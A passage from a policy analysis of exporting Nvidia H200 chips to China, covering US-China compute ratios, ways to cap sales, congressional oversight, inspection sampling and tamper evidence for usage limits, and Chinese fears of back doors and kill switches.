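| Chips made in 2026, by IFP's estimates | 19.6 million | 0.63 million | 31 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei | 19.6 million | 0.88 million | 22 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| All chips in each country at the start of 2026 | 15.1 million | 1.8 million | 8.4 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| The same, plus chips that Chinese companies use abroad | 15.1 million | 2.8 million | 5.4 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |

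The Chinese stocks in the last two rows are ChinaTalk's estimates. The American stock is a rough calculation that starts with IFP's figure for all Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025, adds chips from other American designers, and then counts only the three-quarters located in the United States. The resulting ratio is 8.4 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the current ratio a little higher, at between 9 and 12. Epoch AI's older data on supercomputers, which CNAS cites, imply a ratio of about 5 to 1 in early 2025.

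The same sale cuts the ratio by 58% in the first row and by 24% in the last. McGuire's estimate also depends on how much computing power China would install without the sale. He says that 1 million H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250%, which implies that China would otherwise install about 400,000 H200 equivalents. If the baseline is instead Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, 880,000 H200 equivalents, the increase is 114%.

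The total stock of chips is the better guide to what Chinese developers can do now, because they can train a model on chips from any year. The yearly figures show where the ratio is heading. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. If so, a one-off sale would affect the ratio less each year, as newer American chips outnumbered the ones sold.

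The measured American advantage also depends on the arithmetic used. TPP fully counts newer American chips' fast 4-bit calculations, which developers have hardly begun to use for training. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the American advantage in chips made in 2026 would be 49 to 1 if companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic and 21 to 1 if they stay with 8-bit. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce it to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1, depending on the arithmetic and on how many chips China wanted.

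IFP's Blackwell scenarios show how quickly the lead could shrink without a cap. They concern the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best Blackwell. Trump decided not to allow the B30A's sale.

| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in new computing |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| No exports, but smuggling continues | 11 or 12 to 1 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 to 1 |
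| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 to 1 |
| All American chip companies sell to China on a large scale | From 1.6 to 1 to a slight Chinese lead |

The lower figure in each range assumes that factories can't make extra chips, so China's purchases leave fewer for everyone else. That assumption matters less for a sale of 880,000 H200s. If Nvidia had to make them all new and give up B200s at IFP's rate of 1.7 to 1, the ratio in the first row of the earlier table would fall to 12 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

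Smuggling makes a large difference. IFP assumes that smugglers take 4% of American production, based on a CNAS estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In 2026 that would be just over 1 million H100 equivalents, more than BIS approved. In IFP's baseline, the approved sales alone bring the ratio to 13 to 1, and adding smuggling brings it to 7.7 to 1. If location checks halved the smuggling, the ratio would rise to 9.6 to 1. The checks could therefore be worth a good deal under a cap, provided that the seller didn't use them to justify raising the cap by half a million chips.

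### Ways to set a cap

A seller can define the limit in at least five ways, and each one keeps a different quantity under control.

| Cap set by | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Units shipped | Buyers choose the strongest chip allowed |
| Total performance | Arithmetic speed | It ignores memory, which limits inference |
| Ratio to American computing | The American lead | It needs a good estimate of China's stock |
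| Share of China's own stock | The proportional gain | It lets a stronger rival buy more |
| Lag behind the frontier | The age of the chips | It doesn't limit the quantity |

A cap on the number of chips is the simplest limit, but it has to count weaker products too. The H200 cap leaves out the 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

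A cap on total performance would measure strong and weak chips on the same scale, but a buyer interested in inference could exploit it by choosing chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so a limit equal to 100,000 H200s would allow about 670,000 H20s. An H20 is 20% faster than an H100 at inference, and an H200's memory is 40% faster than an H100's. If memory speed determines how fast the chips generate text, the H20s could generate between five and six times as much as the H200s. To prevent this, a seller would need a second limit on total memory bandwidth. The January rule's limit on the bandwidth of each chip would not be enough.

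Moolenaar proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of the American total, counting both the chips China makes and those it buys. AI Frontiers suggests a slightly looser 8 or 9 to 1, because it takes the administration's wish to sell as given. With a target ratio r, the permitted sale is

x = U/r − C.

If the United States has 15.1 million H100 equivalents and the target is a US-to-China ratio of 8 to 1, China would be allowed about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk estimates that China already has 1.8 million, which would leave room for about 90,000 more. If the current ratio is 12 to 1, which AI Frontiers describes as possible, China has only 1.26 million and could buy 630,000. Under Moolenaar's target and ChinaTalk's estimate, it could buy none.

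The ratio also makes counting mistakes serious. If analysts miss 300,000 Chinese chips, the formula lets the seller ship 300,000 too many. Moolenaar would rely on a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies, but AI Frontiers objects that they are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that a wrong figure would affect a whole year's orders. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. A seller worried about such errors could set a stricter ratio than it wanted, or count smuggled chips at the top of the estimated range.

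A cap of, say, 10% of China's own stock would be less sensitive to counting errors. An undercount of 300,000 chips would make the permitted sale 30,000 too small. The cap would also limit the proportional gain directly, since each sale could raise China's computing power by no more than a tenth. But the limit would have to cover a fixed period, because repeated sales of 10% would compound. China would also be allowed to buy more chips as it built more of its own.

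The last approach is to keep China a fixed time behind. AI Frontiers reports that the administration planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". This limits how good the chips are but not how many are sold. IFP calculated that Chinese developers could match an American training supercomputer by buying more H200s, at about 50% extra cost, which a government might well subsidise. The permitted chips would also improve as fast as American chips, even if Chinese chips did not. Moolenaar and AI Frontiers would instead base the limit on the chips China can make in commercial quantities. Moolenaar would allow slightly better chips, and AI Frontiers only chips that match them. Either standard would probably have excluded the H200 when they wrote, since IFP put it 32% ahead of Huawei's 910C in processing power and 50% ahead in memory bandwidth.

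A lag can also refer to a country's total computing power. If the American total grows by a factor g each year, a ratio of r to 1 means that China has what the United States had

ln r / ln g

years earlier. At threefold growth, Moolenaar's 10 to 1 is a lag of about 25 months, and 2 to 1 is less than eight months. If growth slowed to twofold, 10 to 1 would mean a lag of 40 months. These are lags in computing power, and the lag in models may be much shorter. Chinese models were only about six to eight months behind in mid-2026, when the computing ratio was probably well above 5 to 1.

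### Who should set the number?

BIS wrote the 50% cap and can change it. CNAS describes the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", and IAPS noted in January that no law prevented the Commerce Department from extending the rule to Blackwell or Rubin chips. The 18-month ban on Blackwell sales now before Congress would partly prevent such an extension.

As Representative Brian Mast introduced it, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give two congressional committees 30 days to review a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or another adversary, and would let Congress block it. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists the act among at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were promoting in November. Senator Jim Banks had a version added to the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures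 AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

A power to review licences does not by itself cap the total number of chips sold. Congress might find each of ten licences for 90,000 chips acceptable, and would notice that it had allowed 900,000 only if it kept track of the total. Review could still make it harder for an administration to raise the limit quietly, because lawmakers would see the large licences before the chips were shipped.

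Nvidia said in November 2026 that Congress should set which chips companies may sell to China and in what quantities. A fixed quantity would be easier for the company to plan around than a policy that Washington could reverse within months. Jensen Huang also accepted, in a statement to lawmakers on 1 December, that national security requires some limits. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him saying that "within those boundaries" America is stronger when its companies compete and win.

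Congress would have to decide what the controls are for before choosing a quantity. Tang and Tran found in February that the policy had left this open. It could be meant to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape how it develops. A fixed limit on China's total computing power would fit the first aim best, though better methods would gradually weaken the limit's effect. A fixed ratio of China's computing power to America's would fit a Congress that mainly wanted to stay ahead, and would let China's computing power grow as fast as America's.

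## How far can limits be trusted on hardware the rival holds?

Usage limits and compute accounting, unlike a volume cap, have to keep working for years after the sale, in the buyer's own building. A Chinese company backed by its government may have the skill and the motive to defeat them. The seller therefore needs much stronger evidence that they would keep working than it would for a customer in, say, Canada.

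### Why a state is harder to stop

Ansari divides possible attackers into commercial companies that want to avoid fees or reporting, well-resourced groups in countries with lax enforcement, and states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. Protection is good enough against the companies and groups if cheating costs more than complying. A state may not care about the cost, because a better military model or a place at the frontier of AI could be worth far more to it than the chips.

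The seller also has less legal recourse in China. A Canadian company that broke its licence conditions would risk being taken to court in Canada, but China's courts and police answer to the government that might want the limits removed.

The cost per chip of defeating a limit on N chips is

F/N + c,

where F is the cost of working out how to do it and c is the cost of then doing it to each chip. If F is $100 million and N is 100,000, the research adds $1,000 a chip, about 1% of what sellers on mainland China's unofficial market have asked for an H200. That wouldn't deter a state, so a great deal depends on c. Ansari argues that laboratory work on individual chips doesn't scale to thousands of them, even for a state. A software flaw that worked on every chip would be far more dangerous, since c would be close to zero. Ansari also worries about a state corrupting chips before they leave the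 factory, which could affect a whole production run.

Security hardware has often failed against people with physical access to it, and Ansari notes that existing confidential-computing products generally don't aim to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia designed the H100's security features for cloud companies, whose customers want protection from one another, but the likely attacker of a usage limit is the chip's owner.

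*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also warns that current protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. But the module is meant to prevent model theft, so its owner would want it to work. A seller imposing a limit on a chip couldn't count on the chip owner's help.

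### Tamper evidence

A safeguard can either prevent the owner from removing the limit or ensure that the seller detects its removal. Ansari considers detection the right standard against a state and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A good seal on a container of uranium will show that the container has been opened, although it won't stop a government from opening it.

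A chip could have a tamper-evident enclosure that would show visible damage if someone opened it, and sensors inside could erase the chip's secret keys. Without its keys, the chip can't sign a reply to the seller, so the seller might learn of the tampering without a visit.

However, a chip that has broken down also stops replying. If 0.45% of chips fail each year, the replacement rate in the fleet of Nvidia chips mentioned earlier, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 450 real failures a year and could hide altered chips among them. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Each device would also log when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps.

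*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says checking for tampering is easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". The H200 lacks the sealed enclosure that verification proposals call for. An inspector could check its serial number and have it sign a message, but ruling out a careful alteration would be much harder.

The auditor's own equipment needs protection too. For devices that record network traffic, Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample. Both sides could vet the devices in advance, and the owner could physically limit how much data the devices send out.

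### How many chips must an inspector examine?

If the owner has altered or removed a fraction f of the chips, and inspectors pick n at random, the probability that they find at least one problem is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a fraction f of the chips are altered or missing, a random sample of n chips misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. If f is 1% and n is 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered or missing chip. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

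The table applies this to a company with 100,000 H200s, again assuming 40% utilisation for training. The last row accounts for the sample being a large part of the total.

| Altered or missing chips | What they could do in 90 days | Chips to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | Repeat Kimi K3's training run | 37 |
| 1,000 | Repeat Kimi K2's training run | About 300 |
| 100 | Fine-tune a model the size of K3 | About 3,000 |
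| 16 | Run K3 as about 150 agents | About 17,000 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a breach large enough to train a leading Chinese model, but poor at catching one that gives an army a few servers. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that getting around rules on AI development takes many compromised chips, while breaking rules on how a model is used takes only a few.

The formula assumes a complete register, because inspectors can't pick a chip they don't know about. It also assumes that the owner can't influence the choice or learn of it early enough to swap in clean chips, and that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, f is effectively 0.5%, and 300 picks have a 78% chance of detecting at least one altered chip.

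A more ordinary danger is that the owner makes excuses for missing chips. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 contains only three altered chips on average. An owner who persuaded the inspectors that those three were away for repair would pass. Inspectors would therefore have to treat every chip the owner failed to produce as a possible breach until they had seen it.

The same arithmetic applies to testing at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. They also suggest assigning devices to customers at random, so that someone who had compromised a batch couldn't arrange to buy all of it.

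### Combining several checks

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using signed pings as a continuous first check, video inspections as periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. If three independent checks each caught 60% of breaches, together they would catch

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

In China the checks wouldn't be fully independent of one another. The government could interfere with the pings, restrict the cameras and refuse inspectors' visas, so one decision could weaken all three.

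Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could also fool cameras by replacing the live feed with AI-generated video of a compliant data centre. They suggest placing each camera in view of another and asking staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code the auditor has just supplied. They would also consider adding laser scanners, which the nuclear industry uses to detect movement around guarded items, because a cheat would then have to fool both kinds of sensor at once.

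The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the risk of relying only on what the owner declares. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the agency at first focused on mechanical inspections of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then began to use a broad range of information about each country as a whole.

A chip seller could look for evidence that doesn't come from the registered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, 10,000 hidden chips would add 10 megawatts to a site that should use 100 megawatts, which would be easy to notice. A hundred would add only 0.1 megawatts, less than the power used for cooling could vary with the weather.

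### What happens after a breach?

Avellar and Grunewald say that their methods detect violations but do not enforce the rules by themselves. Aarne and Petrie add that verification can't force an owner to keep providing evidence. The owner must have reason to expect a penalty for stopping, such as sanctions or the loss of future sales.

In the simplest model, the threat of a penalty deters a buyer if

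gain from cheating < probability of detection × cost of the penalty.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but twice the gain if the chance is 50%. Refusing to sell more H200s may fall well short of the penalty needed, since Beijing already keeps most of them out.

Chips with metered licences would give the seller a stronger penalty. Suppose a company altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips so that they no longer needed licences. If the seller then refused to renew the licences, the other 99,000 chips would stop and the company would lose 99% of its computing power. But the threat weakens as the company alters more chips. If it had altered 90,000, it would lose only 10%.

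The H200s in China have no such licences, so to stop them the seller would have to ask their owner or the Chinese government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead require owners to power down AI hardware if the body overseeing the treaty couldn't be confident that the hardware was free of prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved methods would check that it stayed off. The treaty's members would have accepted this rule in advance, which no buyer of H200s has done.

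With 7,800 altered chips, a company would need 90 days to repeat Kimi K3's training. Inspectors who examined 37 chips a month would have a 95% chance of detecting the alterations on their first visit, when the run was a third complete. But the company would still have the partly trained weights and could continue training on chips the inspectors couldn't reach.

The seller also can't take back a finished model, and Ansari points out that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has published the weights. Switching off the chips after training would slow the next model and limit how much the developer could run the current one, but the rival would keep the ability it had gained.

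### China's fear of back doors

Chinese officials say they fear that American chips contain back doors, which are hidden ways into a system, and kill switches, which let someone disable a device remotely. Their suspicions became public in July 2025, soon after the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. On 20 July, the Ministry of State Security, China's counterintelligence agency, warned that some foreign chips might contain back doors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures Nvidia Over Serious Security Issues in H20 Chip, Demands Explanation*.

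On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking, location and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting materials, citing laws on network security, data security and personal information. Such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains.

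Earlier in 2025, Representative Bill Foster had indeed described a bill that would require chip tracking and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But the regulator relied on what Americans had said about Nvidia's technology, and a plan for future chips is not evidence of a hidden switch in the H20. The timing also suggests a commercial or diplomatic motive. The summons came about two weeks after Washington had lifted its block on the H20, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press story.

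Nvidia denied the claim the same day. The following week it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote for the company that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as tools for finding or wiping a lost phone.

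Nvidia later made its tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which makes it harder to assure a Chinese buyer that the user will always decide which functions a chip has. The decision doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial that its chips have kill switches, because a location check is not a kill switch.

The features that would reassure the seller most would also worry the buyer most. A licence that the seller can withhold gives a foreign government power over the buyer's data centres, while a location ping reveals little and does not limit what the chips can do.

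A company might accept that risk. If it expects an H200 to last five years and sees a 10% chance at the start of each year that Washington will permanently stop renewing the licence, it can expect about 3.7 years of use on average. A Huawei chip that is half as fast, but that Washington can't switch off, would do as much work in five years as an H200 does in 2.5, so the H200 is still the better choice on this measure.

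The Chinese government has more to lose than any one company buying the chips. The US government could switch off every licensed chip at once, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when China might need them most. The Chinese government also has to consider the hospitals, banks and public services that might depend on the chips. It could reasonably forbid a purchase that looked sensible to each company.

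Other countries might have similar doubts. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly over fears of American control through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also played a part, so the example shows that such fears can matter, but not how many chip sales they would prevent. China has restricted imports of the H200 even though the chip has no usage limit, so it is hard to tell how much difference adding one would make.

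### Would open designs help?

Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the security components in the open, so that buyers can look for back doors themselves. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security processors. But experts can miss a deliberate weakness even in a published design. The US National Security Agency, for example, has been suspected of planting subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that engineers from rival countries review the design together and demand a reason for every choice. If suspicion remained, the countries could design new components jointly.

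Firmware and processor logic suit this kind of review best. The physical enclosure is harder to review because engineers have no equally reliable way to prove it is secure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each bloc a strong reason to make them hard to open.

The buyer would also need to know that its chips matched the published design. It could pick 300 at random and have its own laboratories examine them, which would give it a 95% chance of finding a change that affected 1% of all the chips. If every chip contained the same hidden function, the laboratories would only have to recognise it in one of them.

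Openness can reduce the buyer's fear of hidden functions, but not its objection to a function it knows about. Even if the design of a metered licence were fully published, the United States could still use it to stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues have proposed requiring several governments to approve important decisions, which could prevent one country from abusing this power. But if China were one of them, it could use a veto to block action against its own breach, and without a veto the other governments could still use the power against China. Ansari finds that nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail, and notes that the IAEA, the usual model, works with the consent of its members and can't remotely disable their nuclear facilities.

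### Would the mechanisms weaken everyone's chips?

Some security specialists argue that adding controls would also put American companies and allies at risk, because they use the same chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that an attacker who found a flaw in a location mechanism might learn where sensitive military or government chips were. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might shut down systems that depended on them, including those in hospitals. Older chips could keep the flaw for years after the rules had changed. Joseph Hoefer makes a similar point about location in Tech Policy Press, and adds that lawful companies would bear most of the burden.

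Critics often cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while giving the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the part that gave the government access. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check is very different from the Clipper chip, which was new hardware with secret algorithms, designed to give the government access to private messages. A location check could be a software update that uses signing functions already in the chip. It would run separately from the customer's work and couldn't read data or slow the chip down. Companies would hold the results and notify the government only if they had credible evidence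 of diversion or tampering.

This is a good answer for location checks, although any new software can contain mistakes. It is much weaker for usage limits, because a metered licence has to be able to stop a chip, and an attacker who gained control of the licence could do the same. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law was worried about moving from location checks to controls of this kind, because the Senate's version of the bill told officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work.

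CSIS recommends an independent review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology before the government requires any mechanism in chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls demands for more study a delaying tactic. That criticism is fair for location checks, because Nvidia already uses them on a large scale. But a review seems well worth the time for usage limits, because nobody has tested them against a determined owner.

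Nvidia could also protect other customers by putting a usage limit only in chips made for China, just as it reduced the H20's performance for that market. American hospitals would face no added risk. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, or $5,000 a chip if Nvidia sold 100,000 of them, though adapting an existing design should cost less. Chinese buyers would also have even more reason to distrust a chip that Nvidia sold only to them.
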